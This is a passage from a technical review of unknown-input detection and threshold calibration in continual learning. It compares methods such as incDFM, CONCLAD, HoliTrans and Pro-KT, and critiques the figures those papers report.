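| TinyImageNet, 7 steps | 51.0% | 55.5% | 66.4% | 67.3% | 42.3% | 45.1% |

Accuracy rose by 4 to 5 points, but AUROC rose by less than one point in three of the four tests. At the last step of the seven-step test, LUCIR had the higher AUROC (66.3% against 65.6%). Most of the gain in OSCR therefore comes from better classification of known classes.

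The ablation also gives little support to the idea of reserved space. L_dis has no effect on the first task because there is no earlier network to stay close to, so the comparison there should show the effect of leaving out the reserved prototypes. OSCR was 68.7% with them in the loss and 67.8% without, although Yang and colleagues write that including them gave the lowest value. Over the eight steps, average OSCR was 45.1% with only L_ce and L_dis, 46.1% with the virtual images and their correction added, 47.5% with the correction for old classes added instead, and 49.1% with the full method. In RARL, protecting old classes therefore helped more than the virtual images did.

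### Mixed features on a graph

Graphs are harder to blend than images because each node depends on its links to others. OGCIL, Chen and colleagues' method for open-set class-incremental learning on graphs, therefore blends features. A variational autoencoder learns a prototype for each class and arranges the compressed features of that class around it. To replay an old class, the method draws a random point near the class's prototype and decodes it into features. It then makes pseudo-unknowns by mixing the features of two classes, which may be new classes or replayed old ones. BER avoids mixing old classes, but its objection may not apply here because generated features vary more than the few typical examples in a buffer.

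The loss draws a sphere around each prototype, pulling known nodes towards the prototype of their own class and pushing pseudo-unknowns away from every prototype. G²Pxy instead gathers all pseudo-unknowns into one extra class. Chen and colleagues object that unknown inputs may come from many classes with nothing in common. When they replaced their loss with one that used a single "unknown" prototype, OSCR fell markedly.

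OGCIL had the highest AUROC and OSCR on all five graphs. Its AUROC lead over the next-best method ranged from 0.3 points on a co-authorship graph to 9.1 points on a graph of computer products that customers buy together.

### Recruiting unknowns from an unlabelled batch

Real unknown inputs are available without labels if the model can collect what it meets in use. The difficulty is to pick them out from the known inputs that arrive with them. Rios, Ahuja and colleagues, in *incDFM*, do this in several rounds. They use a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet images without labels. For each known class they store a principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which the features of that class vary most. Projecting an input onto those directions and back loses little if the input belongs to the class. The size of the loss is the reconstruction error:

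FRE(u, T) = ‖u − T†Tu‖

Here u is the feature vector, T is the projection for the class and T† maps the result back. For each input in the batch, the method computes S_old, the smallest error over all known classes. It then proceeds in rounds:

1. It recruits a small share of the batch with the highest S_old, which are the inputs least like any known class.
2. It fits a new projection to the recruits and computes S_new, the error of every input under that projection.
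3. It ranks the remaining inputs by S_old / (λS_new), where λ is a constant, and recruits the highest. These are unlike the known classes and like the earlier recruits.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until a check on held-out known inputs suggests that no unknown ones are left, or until it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

A batch might contain a cat in an odd pose, with an S_old of 6, and a motorbike, with an S_old of 5. Any threshold on S_old that selects the motorbike also selects the cat. But if the first round has already selected some more obvious motorbikes, S_new might be 1 for this motorbike and 4 for the cat. With λ = 1, the ratio is 5 for the motorbike and 1.5 for the cat, so the motorbike ranks first.

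Ranking a batch of inputs is a different problem from judging one input at a time. The motorbike ranks high because the batch contains other motorbikes. On its own, it would have seemed less likely to be unknown than the cat. A deployed classifier has to judge its first motorbike before any others arrive. He and Zhu, in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection In Unsupervised Continual Learning*, also work with unlabelled data but score each input separately, using only the current model's outputs. On CIFAR-100 in tasks of five classes, their correction for recency bias and low confidence raised the average AUROC from 67.9% for the softmax maximum to 75.4%.

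incDFM also knows more about the batch than a developer usually would. It assumes exactly one new class per task, and in the main tests about half of the inputs belonged to it. When known inputs outnumbered new ones by four to one, average precision on CIFAR-10, with the unknown class as positive, fell only from 98.2% to 95.0%. For the softmax score it fell from 63.5% to 34.6%, although some of that drop is automatic, since an uninformative score would fall from 50% to 20%.

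*CONCLAD* (Rios, Ndiour and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that a batch contains only one new class. If a batch contains both motorbikes and boats, incDFM fits one projection to the two together, which describes neither well. In CONCLAD, a person labels a few inputs. In the main results this is 0.625% or 1.25% of the batch, which is 50 or 100 inputs out of 8,000. CONCLAD uses these labels to fit a projection for each new class and train a small classifier that assigns provisional labels. In each round it accepts the 20% of predicted new inputs with the highest confidence, and uses more of the available labels on ambiguous ones. CONCLAD falls outside the strict setting because the person labels some unknowns.

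CONCLAD benefits from both its provisional labels and its multiple rounds. Its average AUROC over four datasets was 87.4%, which fell by 16.8 points without the provisional labels and by 11.2 points with only a single round. Choosing at random which inputs to label lowered it by only 3.9 points, so most of the benefit comes from how CONCLAD uses the labels.

### How wrong recruits spread errors

A recruiting method trains on its own decisions. Suppose a batch contains 100 motorbikes and 100 cats, and a threshold recruits 80 motorbikes and 30 cats. The model then learns a "motorbike" class in which 27% of the examples are cats. It becomes more likely to label cats as motorbikes, and its test for what is familiar now relies on a distorted class. This makes it harder to recognise new inputs in the next task, so the next class may contain even more errors.

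Rios and colleagues measured this effect by comparing two versions of each detector. One updated itself with its own recruits and the other with the true unknowns. The average AUROC values were:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, own recruits | CIFAR-10, true unknowns | CIFAR-100, own recruits | CIFAR-100, true unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| incDFM | 98.2% | 98.2% | 95.9% | 96.1% |
| Same features, one threshold | 74.0% | 83.0% | 63.8% | 65.2% |
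| Mahalanobis | 75.2% | 75.8% | 58.6% | 58.8% |
| Softmax maximum | 66.6% | 73.8% | 45.7% | 67.2% |
| ODIN | 81.6% | 87.3% | 56.0% | 69.5% |

On CIFAR-100, grouped into 20 broad classes, the softmax score performed below chance when its detector was trained on examples it had itself selected as unknown. incDFM's performance barely dropped under the same conditions. Avoiding wrong selections cannot fully explain incDFM's advantage, because it also led by a wide margin when every detector was trained on the true unknowns.

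Errors in recruiting also harm classification. At the end of the CIFAR-10 sequence, a classifier trained on incDFM's recruits was 92.0% accurate, compared with 94.0% for one trained on the true unknowns. Recruiting with a single threshold resulted in 75.2% accuracy, and recruiting with the softmax score resulted in 59.9%.

### Gains in detection and costs in accuracy

Pseudo-unknowns could make a model reject or confuse known inputs, so a gain in AUROC needs to be set against known-class accuracy. The table gives changes in percentage points:

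| Method and test | Compared with | AUROC | Known-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real outliers, CIFAR-100 without a sequence | energy score | +8.9 | −0.5 |
| BER, CIFAR-100 with iCaRL | energy score | +3.8 | 0 |
| RARL, CIFAR-100 in 8 steps | LUCIR | +2.7 | +5.4 |
| OGCIL, graph of photography products | OpenWGL, an open-set graph method | +8.2 | −0.2 |
| OGCIL, large citation graph | EWC, which protects important parameters | +11.0 | −4.7 |

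BER is designed not to change accuracy, because the original classifier still chooses the class. However, it needs a second classifier that must be trained after every task, and its features cannot adapt to the pseudo-unknowns. RARL and OGCIL also change the features, but they are compared with entirely different learners, so the changes in accuracy do not isolate the effect of the pseudo-unknowns. On the citation graph, EWC classified 46.1% of known nodes correctly, compared with 41.4% for OGCIL, so a developer who mainly needs correct labels would still do better with EWC.

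### Do models learn to reject only what resembles the substitutes?

A common objection to pseudo-unknowns is that the model may learn to recognise only them, and not real unknowns. For example, a blended image of a bird and a fish looks like a double exposure, and a network could learn to reject double exposures without getting any better at rejecting images of an unknown class such as motorbikes.

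The BER ablation is an indirect test. The new-class blends alone raised AUROC by 3.3 points for handwritten digits, 3.1 for house numbers and 3.5 for textures. Digits don't look much like blended photographs of everyday objects, so the model must have learned something more general than how to spot a blend. But the gains were only 0.6 and 0.9 points on the two near datasets, which are most like the new classes that open-set recognition mainly aims to detect. The blends therefore seem to generalise to inputs that look very different, but much less to new classes of the same kind.

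RARL's results are consistent with this, since its unknowns came from the same dataset as its known classes and its AUROC gains were mostly below one point. OGCIL did much better on two of its five graphs, so mixing is not always weak against unknowns from the same source. Real outliers helped on all six test sets that Liu and colleagues used with CIFAR-10, cutting FPR95 on textures from 52.8% to 5.3%. But a large web collection probably contains images similar to those in many of these test sets, so this result does not answer the objection either.

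A direct test would train the same model with several kinds of pseudo-unknown and measure how detection varies with each kind's similarity to the test unknowns. It would also need to handle old classes the same way throughout, because much of the improvement from both BER and RARL comes from how they treat those classes.

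## How can a threshold be set without labelled unknowns?

A developer who has only examples of known classes can limit how many known inputs a model rejects, but not how many unknown inputs it accepts. The simplest method sets the threshold from the scores of known inputs held out of training. Other methods add an assumption about the unknown classes, usually that they resemble either known classes hidden from the model or points between known classes.

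### What held-out known inputs can guarantee

Suppose a developer holds back 99 photographs of known classes and scores them after training. If the model rejects every input that scores below the fifth smallest of these scores, it rejects 5% of new known inputs on average. This is because a new known input is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among the 100 scores, and the model rejects it if it takes one of the lowest five. The argument works for any distribution of scores. It requires only that the held-back photographs and the new known inputs are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change any probability, as with random draws from the same source.

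Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express this rule as a statistical test. For n calibration inputs x_i, the p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs with S(x_i) ≤ S(x)) / (n + 1)

and the model rejects x if p(x) is at most α, here 5%. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so with fewer than 19 calibration inputs the model could never reject anything at this level.

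The 5% rejection rate is an average over possible calibration sets, but a developer has only one. With 99 scores, the actual rejection rate has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, and it exceeds 8% for nearly one calibration set in ten. With 999 scores and a threshold at the fiftieth smallest, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points. An unlucky set affects every later decision in the same direction. If its scores happen to be low, all new inputs get higher p-values, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates.

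Bates and colleagues therefore also construct p-values that hold for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, and not only on average. In a simple version with a single threshold, the model rejects only inputs that score below the second smallest of the 99 scores. The rejection rate then stays at or below 5% for about 96% of calibration sets. But this lower threshold gives an average rejection rate of only 2%, so more unknown inputs may pass.

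The shared calibration set also matters when a developer tests a whole batch for unknowns. Fisher's method combines a batch's p-values into one test of whether all its inputs are known. Bates and colleagues proved that when a large batch has three times as many inputs as the calibration set, this test raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time if it is designed to raise one 5% of the time.

A developer who sends rejected inputs to people for labelling may care more about what share of them belong to known classes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits this share. It sorts the m p-values of a batch, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, and rejects the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that the limit holds on average even though the p-values are all computed from the same calibration set.

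However, the procedure can require a lot of calibration data. Suppose a batch of 1,000 inputs contains ten unknowns that score below every calibration input, and the developer wants at most 10% of rejected inputs to be known. With 99 calibration scores, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01, and about 20 inputs have it. The procedure would need 100 inputs with that p-value to reject them, so it rejects nothing. With 9,999 calibration scores, it would typically reject all ten unknowns and about one known input.

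### Why known data cannot limit false acceptances

None of these guarantees limits the FPR. (Bates and colleagues bound a "false positive rate", but they mean the rate at which a detector rejects known inputs.) A threshold that accepts 95% of cats has an FPR of zero if motorbikes score below every cat, and 95% if motorbikes have the same scores as cats. The calibration set is the same in both cases, so no calculation on it can distinguish them.

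A larger training set does not solve this problem in general. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended their 2022 paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, which asked when an algorithm can learn to detect unknowns from known examples alone. They call detection learnable if some algorithm A satisfies

E[R_D(A(S)) − inf_h R_D(h)] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0

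for every combination D of known and unknown classes under consideration. S is a training set of n known examples, R_D is the expected loss on a mix of known and unknown inputs, and inf_h R_D(h) is the lowest loss that any available classifier h could achieve. The algorithm must therefore approach the best possible result at a rate that does not depend on which unknowns appear.

Their first impossibility theorem shows that detection is not learnable when D can be anything, unless the available classifiers all make the same accept-or-reject decisions. The difficulty arises because known and unknown inputs can overlap. Suppose one region of feature space contains 10% of known inputs and 50% of unknown ones. If one test input in ten is unknown, rejecting the region causes errors on 9% of all inputs and accepting it causes errors on 5%, so the model should accept. If half of the inputs are unknown,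 rejecting causes errors on 5% and accepting causes errors on 25%, so the model should reject. The training data contain no information about which case applies.

A second theorem shows that detection can remain unlearnable even when known and unknown classes never share an input. Under mild conditions, this happens whenever the set of available classifiers has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how flexibly they can divide inputs into groups. Ordinary neural networks generally have a finite VC dimension. For fully connected networks, detection in this setting is learnable only if there are finitely many possible inputs. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256^3072 possible images of the size used in CIFAR-100, so meeting it offers little practical help.

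Fang and colleagues also found that, when the known classes have one of a finite number of distributions, detection is learnable if and only if a single classifier can come arbitrarily close to the best result on the known classes and on every set of unknowns under consideration. They expect this condition to hold when unknown images clearly differ from known ones in both content and style. It is less likely to hold for a class that arrives later from the same dataset, and a developer cannot check it without knowing something about that class.

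In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider existing theory too pessimistic because reasonably good detectors exist in practice. They distinguish uniform from non-uniform learnability and show that several negative results become positive under the non-uniform definition. In general, a non-uniform guarantee lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case. That may explain why detectors can work, but a developer who doesn't know which case applies still cannot tell whether they have enough data.

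### How retraining makes a threshold stale

Training on another task also breaks the guarantee for known inputs. If training on birds lowers the scores of cats, the old threshold rejects more than 5% of cats. The old calibration scores and the scores of new cats come from different networks, so they are no longer exchangeable.

*Continual Calibration* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) measured this effect in language models that learned a sequence of tasks. The models returned a set of possible answers to each question instead of rejecting unknown classes, with a threshold chosen so that the set would contain the correct answer 90% of the time. Leaving out the correct answer corresponds roughly to rejecting a known input. In the most extreme case, the share of sets containing the correct answer fell from 92% to 61% over five tasks, while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting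 value.

Methods that reduce forgetting did not solve the problem. On a mixed sequence of tasks with the model Llama-3 8B, replaying 5% of the earlier training data reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.3 to 1.7 points, but coverage, the share of sets with the correct answer, still fell by 22.8 points. Recomputing the threshold worked much better:

| Threshold | Loss of coverage |
|---|---|
| Never updated | 33.1 points |
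| Recomputed from the latest task only | 12.8 points |
| One threshold from all tasks together | 5.6 points |
| One threshold per task, 200 held-out examples each | 1.8 points |
| One threshold per task, 1,000 fresh examples each | 1.1 points |

The examples used to set the threshold must stay out of training, including replay. Inputs from a replay buffer tend to score higher than new inputs of the same class because the network has trained on them. A threshold set from them would be too high and would reject too many new inputs from known classes. Holding out 200 examples for each of eight tasks requires storing 1,600 labelled examples. With 50 per task, the loss of coverage was 4.8 points. A learner that keeps no earlier data, such as the one by Udayangani and colleagues, cannot recalibrate this way.

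The most accurate option also requires the task identity at test time, because each task has its own threshold. A class-incremental model isn't given the task identity, but it can use a single threshold set on held-out examples pooled from all tasks. Shihab and colleagues proved that a pooled threshold guarantees the target rejection rate only for the mixture of tasks as a whole, so results may be much worse on old tasks than on new ones. The guarantee also requires the mixture in the pool to match actual use. If the pool contains equal numbers of cats and birds but users mostly send photographs of cats, the overall rejection rate can differ from a 5% target.

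A class-incremental model could also calibrate each class separately and reject an input only if its p-value is at most 5% for every class. It would then reject at most 5% of cats on average, because a cat would have to fail the test for its own class to be rejected. This requires at least 19 held-out examples of each class. Unknown inputs also get more chances to pass as the number of classes grows. If an unknown input had an independent 2% chance of passing each test, it would have an 18% chance of passing at least one of ten tests and an 87% chance of passing at least one of a hundred.

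Recalibration restores the rejection rate for known inputs but not their separation from unknown ones. If cats' scores have fallen by 1 and motorbikes' scores have stayed the same, the new threshold is also lower by 1, and more motorbikes are accepted as known. The developer would see 5% of cats rejected, as intended, but would not see the higher FPR.

### Thresholds from means and standard deviations

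Many systems use a simpler rule, which sets the threshold a fixed number of standard deviations from the average score of a class. Gummadi, Kent and colleagues (2022), in *SHELS*, trained a network to represent each class by its own combination of high-level features. The score for class c is s_c(x) = w_cᵀφ(x), where w_c is the weight vector of the class and φ(x) are the features. The network picks the class with the highest score and rejects the input if that score is not above

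η_c = μ_c − σ_c

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of s_c over the training images of class c that the network classifies correctly.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, this rule rejects about 16% of known inputs. For other distributions the share can be as high as 50%, by Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie below a given number of standard deviations under its mean:

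| Threshold below the mean | Rejected if scores are normal | Maximum for any distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 31% | 80% |
| 1 | 16% | 50% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 27% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 10% |

These figures apply to new images only if those images score like the training images. New images of known classes usually score somewhat lower, so Gummadi and colleagues' method probably rejects more of them than the table implies. Setting the threshold at a quantile of held-out scores would avoid both problems.

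Liu, Meer and colleagues (2026) use a much more lenient rule in *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics*, which describes a system for identifying drones by their radio signals. They compute the Mahalanobis distance from a signal to each known type of drone, and assume that the distances within each type are roughly normal. They reject a signal if its distance to the nearest type is at least three standard deviations above that type's average. They call this a 99.7% boundary, but that figure applies when both tails of a normal distribution are cut off. This rule cuts off only the upper tail, so it would accept 99.9% of known signals.

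Liu, Meer and colleagues recompute the averages, covariances and thresholds after each new batch of classes, which keeps the thresholds up to date. However, their replay memory holds at most ten signals for each old class. If the new statistics come from this memory, they will be unreliable. None of ten numbers can be more than 2.85 standard deviations above their average, so the threshold would lie beyond every stored example, whatever their values.

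Moving the threshold from one standard deviation to three reduces the expected rejection rate for known inputs by a factor of more than 100. Neither rule depends on how many unknown inputs it lets through.

### Hiding the correct class

A developer can estimate false acceptances by treating known classes as unknown. *PACO* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this without retraining the network. The system learns a set of labelled classes and then receives a stream of unlabelled inputs, some from new classes. It must immediately assign each input to a known class, an existing group of new inputs, or a new group.

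To set a threshold, the method computes the same statistic twice for each labelled example, first with all known classes available and then with the correct class hidden. Suppose a photograph of a cat has a similarity of 0.8 to cats, 0.4 to dogs and 0.3 to birds. Its highest similarity is 0.8 with all classes available and 0.4 with cats hidden. The gap between the two highest similarities falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The first set of values represents known inputs and the second represents unknown ones. The method then chooses the threshold that maximises balanced accuracy:

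½ (share of known values ≥ τ + share of hidden-class values < τ)

The method calibrates one threshold for the gap, another for the highest similarity, and a third that determines whether an input joins a group of new inputs or starts its own. To set the third threshold, the method replays the labelled examples in random order as though every class were new. The first example of each class should start a group, and later ones should join that group.

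Hiding a class in this way takes little computation, but it probably makes unknowns look easier to detect than they are. The network has already trained on cats and learned to separate them from dogs. It has not trained on a real unknown class, so inputs from that class may lie closer to the dogs than hidden cats do. A threshold calibrated on hidden cats may therefore be too low.

The system's average accuracy over seven datasets was 57.7%, compared with 45.9% for the best earlier method in the comparison. It formed 194 groups for a dataset with 200 bird species, but 367 for one with 196 types of car. These figures measure grouping as well as rejection, so they do not show how accurate the calibrated thresholds are. On the bird dataset, accuracy fell from 49.7% to 47.1% when Tang and colleagues stopped one threshold from adapting to the stream. It fell to 23.7% without the training loss that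 keeps known classes apart, so the features mattered far more than adapting that threshold.

### Does HoliTrans's search use real unknowns?

*Exploring Open-world Continual Learning with Knowns-Unknowns Knowledge Transfer* introduces HoliTrans, which also searches for the best threshold but appears to use real unknown inputs to find it. HoliTrans fine-tunes a pretrained network on the first task, then freezes it. It scores each input by its highest similarity to any class prototype and sets the threshold to r times the average score of the training examples.

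To choose r, HoliTrans generates two kinds of artificial features: positive pseudo-samples around each prototype, which count as known, and negative ones around points between pairs of prototypes, which count as unknown. It then searches for the r that gives the most correct decisions.

The published algorithm adds the pseudo-samples to the test set and uses the combined set to search for a threshold. It maximises the number of known inputs that the model accepts plus the number of unknown inputs that it rejects. (The printed inequality signs are reversed for a similarity score.) This count requires a label of known or unknown for each real test input, and the experiments treat test images of classes not yet learned as unknown. As written, the search therefore uses labelled unknowns, the same ones used to evaluate the method.

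However, one sentence in the paper describes the pseudo-test set as consisting of negative pseudo-samples. If the search used only pseudo-samples, HoliTrans would need no labelled unknowns. The released code could show which version produced the results. Until someone checks it, HoliTrans's FPR of 19.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 39.7% for the next-best method, is not good evidence that known data alone can produce a suitable threshold.

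On a second dataset, of objects filmed against changing backgrounds, the chosen threshold may have kept HoliTrans's FPR low by making it reject many known images. HoliTrans had an accuracy and an AUROC of 74.8%, and an FPR of 9.7%. The test had almost equal numbers of known and unknown images, so the identical accuracy and AUROC suggest that both were calculated from accept-or-reject decisions. If so, the TPR was about 59%, which means HoliTrans rejected about two in five known images.

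### Leaving out one class at a time

Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez (2023), in *Continual Improvement of Threshold-Based Novelty Detection*, go further than hiding a class at test time and leave it out of training as well. They keep the SHELS network and its scores but replace the fixed threshold with μ_c − ησ_c, where η is a number to be found from the data. If a model starts with five known classes, their method works as follows:

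1. It trains five models, each without one of the five classes.
2. For each model, it measures how many standard deviations each score lies below its class average, both for known images that the model classifies correctly and for images of the left-out class.
3. It tries these values as candidates for η and keeps the one that best balances accepting known images and rejecting the left-out class.
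4. It averages the five values of η and uses the result in a model trained on all five classes.
5. When a new class arrives with labels, but before the model learns it, the method finds the η that would have been best for detecting that class. It averages this value with the current η and uses the result for the next unknown class.
6. After the model has learned the class, the method recomputes μ_c and σ_c for every known class with the updated network.

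Step 5 uses labelled examples of an unknown class only when that class is about to become known. Training the model on the class requires these examples anyway, so the step requires no extra labels. The threshold that first detected the class was set without them.

For comparison, Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez also tested a version that looks ahead at the next unknown class and chooses the best η for it. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with five random digits as the first known classes and the others arriving one at a time. The table gives averages over ten runs in which the search maximised the geometric mean of the accuracies on known and unknown images. Total accuracy is the share of all test images that receive the correct answer, whether a class or "unknown":

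| Known classes | Fixed rule, η = 1 | Leave-one-out | Look-ahead | η from leave-one-out | η from look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.4% | 91.8% | 92.9% | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| 6 | 68.0% | 76.8% | 83.1% | 1.56 | 1.17 |
| 7 | 50.9% | 57.7% | 61.8% | 1.36 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 47.4% | 53.3% | 55.8% | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 41.3% | 54.2% | 54.6% | 0.69 | 0.56 |

(The paper defines total accuracy as the plain mean of the accuracies on known and unknown images, but the reported values match this share instead.)

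The first estimate was almost exactly right, which supports the idea that left-out digits resemble unknown digits. The best value then fell quickly as the network learned more classes, and the updates lagged behind. Each update averages the previous estimate with the best value for the class just learned, so the influence of the original estimate halves each time. With nine known classes, for example, η was the average of 0.98 and 0.40.

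The gains are less certain than they appear from the averages. Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez used t-tests to compare each result with the fixed rule and corrected for the number of comparisons. For total accuracy on MNIST, only the gain with nine known classes remained significant after correction (p = 0.03). The gain of almost nine points with six classes had a p-value of 0.01 before correction and 0.12 after. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 15 points for the leave-one-out method with six classes.

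The results also depended on which measure the search maximised. When it maximised total accuracy instead of the geometric mean, none of the gains in total accuracy on MNIST was significant. With five known classes, total accuracy was 88.1%, compared with 91.7% for the fixed rule.

### When a higher total hides a worse classifier

On the other two datasets, CIFAR-10 and the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, total accuracy can rise while the model becomes less useful. A model that rejected every input would classify no known image correctly but would still get credit for all the unknown ones. Its total accuracy follows from the number of images in each test:

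| Test | Total, fixed rule | Total, leave-one-out | Total, rejecting everything | Known images correct, fixed rule | Known images correct, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9 known classes | 41.3% | 54.2% | 40% | 54.2% | 48.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 5 | 72.6% | 72.3% | 55% | 79.5% | 72.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 9 | 17.2% | 35.1% | 40% | 28.7% | 24.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 | 54.9% | 58.2% | 50% | 55.0% | 30.2% |
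| CIFAR-10, 9 | 7.7% | 25.0% | 36% | 12.0% | 5.3% |

There was no gain on Fashion-MNIST with five known classes. With nine, the gains on both datasets were statistically significant, but rejecting every image would have scored higher. On CIFAR-10, the model with the new threshold classified only 5.3% of known images correctly, fewer than random guessing among nine classes would. The network had already forgotten most of what it had learned, which changing the threshold cannot fix. Even with five known classes, accuracy on those classes fell by 25 points on CIFAR-10, although Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez describe the loss of known-class accuracy as slight.

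The method also serves a different goal from a quantile threshold. If scores are normal, rejecting 5% of known inputs corresponds to an η of 1.64. The look-ahead value for nine digits was 0.56, which would reject about 29% of known inputs to catch more unknown ones. That may be reasonable when the two groups are equally common, but if unknown inputs are rare, most rejected inputs will be known. The geometric mean does not account for how common unknown inputs are, so a developer who expects few of them may want to first cap the share of known inputs rejected. The left-out classes can then be used to estimate the FPR at that cap, although the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely those classes resemble the real unknowns.

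Training takes the most computation at the start. Five initial classes require five extra models, and a hundred would require a hundred, though a developer could reduce the number by leaving out groups of classes. Afterwards the method trains only one model, because it can search for η using scores it has already computed.

The storage requirement is harder to avoid. Step 6 uses all the training images of every earlier class, and a developer who can keep all of them could also retrain the network from scratch. Keeping only a few images per class would make the thresholds less reliable. With 20 images of a class, the estimated average is typically off by 0.22 standard deviations. If a threshold is meant to reject 16% of known inputs, an error of that size changes the rate to about 11% or 22%, depending on its direction.

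## Does it help to know which task an input comes from?

A separate threshold for each task can account for differences in score levels between tasks, but the model then needs a way to choose which threshold to apply to each input.

Developers know the boundaries between tasks during training. A method can therefore use statistics for each task, such as average scores, even when the task of a test input is not given.

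Giving a model the task identity also reduces the number of classes it could mistake an unknown input for. With ten tasks of ten classes each, that number falls from a hundred to ten. The tests by Aljundi and colleagues don't show how much this helps detection, because the models given the task identity also used different learning methods from the models without it.

### A stored threshold for each task

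Pro-KT, which Li and colleagues published in 2024, allows a cleaner comparison because the task identity affects only its threshold. The method works as follows:

1. It starts from a frozen pretrained network. For each new task it learns a set of prompts, each with a matching key, and adds them to a "prompt bank". Prompts from earlier tasks do not change.
2. For each input, it computes a feature vector and selects the prompts whose keys are most similar to it. It searches the whole bank, so it doesn't need the task identity here.
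3. It attaches the selected prompts to the input's features and passes the result through the frozen network. A trained classifier then computes the logits.
4. After training on task n, it computes a score s(x_i) for each of the task's N_n training examples and stores a multiple r of their average as the threshold: μ_n = r · (1/N_n) Σ_i s(x_i).
5. At test time, if the method is told that an input belongs to task j, it rejects the input when s(x) ≤ μ_j. Otherwise it uses the threshold of the latest task for every input.

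The paper calls s the "maximum value of unscaled softmax entropy", but elsewhere it describes unscaled logits. Rejecting low values makes sense for the maximum logit but not for entropy.

A threshold set at r times the average score adjusts correctly when all scores are multiplied by the same factor, but not when the same amount is added to them. If the average is 12 and r is 0.75, the threshold is 9. If all scores double, the threshold becomes 18, as it should. If all scores instead rise by 12, the threshold should be 21, but the rule still gives 18, so more unknown inputs may pass. One value of r may therefore be too strict for one task and too lenient for another.

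The stored thresholds can also go out of date even though the pretrained network is frozen, because the classifier keeps changing and the bank gains new prompts. Pro-KT keeps no old images for recomputing the thresholds.

Li and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks and on a sequence of five dissimilar datasets, averaging over five random task orders. They also tested it with the thresholds removed:

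| Test | Threshold | AUROC | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | the input's own task | 92.7% | 39.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | latest task | 91.0% | 41.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | none | 50.0% | 87.6% |
| Five datasets | the input's own task | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Five datasets | latest task | 82.8% | 50.1% |
| Five datasets | none | 46.8% | 88.9% |

Knowing the task helped more on the five datasets, which include birds, clothing and letters. This may be because score levels differ more between these datasets than between groups of CIFAR-100 classes.

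The gain on CIFAR-100 is small enough to be partly chance. The paper doesn't report how much the results varied between task orders, but in a later test of Pro-KT on CIFAR-100, the FPR had a standard deviation of 2.6 points over three runs. There is also no TPR to show whether the tasks' own thresholds were stricter and rejected more known inputs as well.

### How a threshold can change the ranking

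Removing the thresholds changed AUROC, which is odd because AUROC needs no threshold. Thresholds can affect AUROC if the evaluator subtracts each task's threshold from that task's scores before ranking the inputs from all tasks together.

Suppose task A has a known input with a score of 10 and an unknown one with a score of 8, while task B has a known input at 6 and an unknown one at 4. The thresholds are 9 for A and 5 for B:

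| Input | Score | Minus its own task's threshold | Minus B's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, known | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| A, unknown | 8 | −1 | 3 |
| B, known | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| B, unknown | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Pooled AUROC | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |

The known input from B has a lower original score than the unknown input from A, so the pooled AUROC is 3/4. Subtracting each task's own threshold from its scores removes the difference in level between the tasks and raises the AUROC to 1. Subtracting B's threshold from every score leaves the order and the AUROC unchanged, and the model would accept A's unknown input. If the model used A's threshold for every input, it would instead reject B's known input.

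Differences in score level between tasks can lower the pooled AUROC more as the number of tasks grows. Suppose T equally large tasks each separate their own known and unknown inputs perfectly, but their score ranges do not overlap. A known input then scores higher than the unknown inputs of its own task and of every lower-scoring task, which gives a pooled AUROC of ½(1 + 1/T), or 0.75 for two tasks, 0.6 for five and 0.55 for ten. ODIN's weaker results across tasks in the eight-dataset tests by Aljundi and colleagues may be a milder case of this effect.

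### A puzzle in Pro-KT's AUROC

Subtracting the latest threshold from every input's score does not change the order of the scores, so "latest task" and "none" should have the same AUROC, as they do in the example. But on CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 91.0% for Pro-KT with "latest task" and 50.0% with "none". The example therefore does not explain why Pro-KT's AUROC falls so far without thresholds.

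Even the gain from being told the task is hard to explain under their definition of the measure. They say they average the AUROC over past tasks, which normally means ranking each task's inputs separately. In the example, AUROC is 1 within A and 1 within B, whichever threshold is subtracted, so being told the task should not change the average.

Accept-or-reject decisions depend on the threshold, but they cannot explain these figures either. All four AUROC values for the versions with thresholds, including the 92.7%, exceed 1 − FPR/2, the highest AUROC such decisions can give. For example, with the latest threshold on the five datasets, the limit is 75.0% and the reported AUROC is 82.8%.

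The version without thresholds does fit that formula. On CIFAR-100, an AUROC of 50.0% and an FPR of 87.6% imply a TPR of 87.7%, so it would accept known and unknown inputs at almost the same rate. But a model with no threshold should accept everything and have an FPR of 100%, so something must have rejected about 12% of the unknown inputs. Perhaps Li and colleagues calculated the AUROC differently in different rows. The paper doesn't explain this, and the released code may be the only way to find out.

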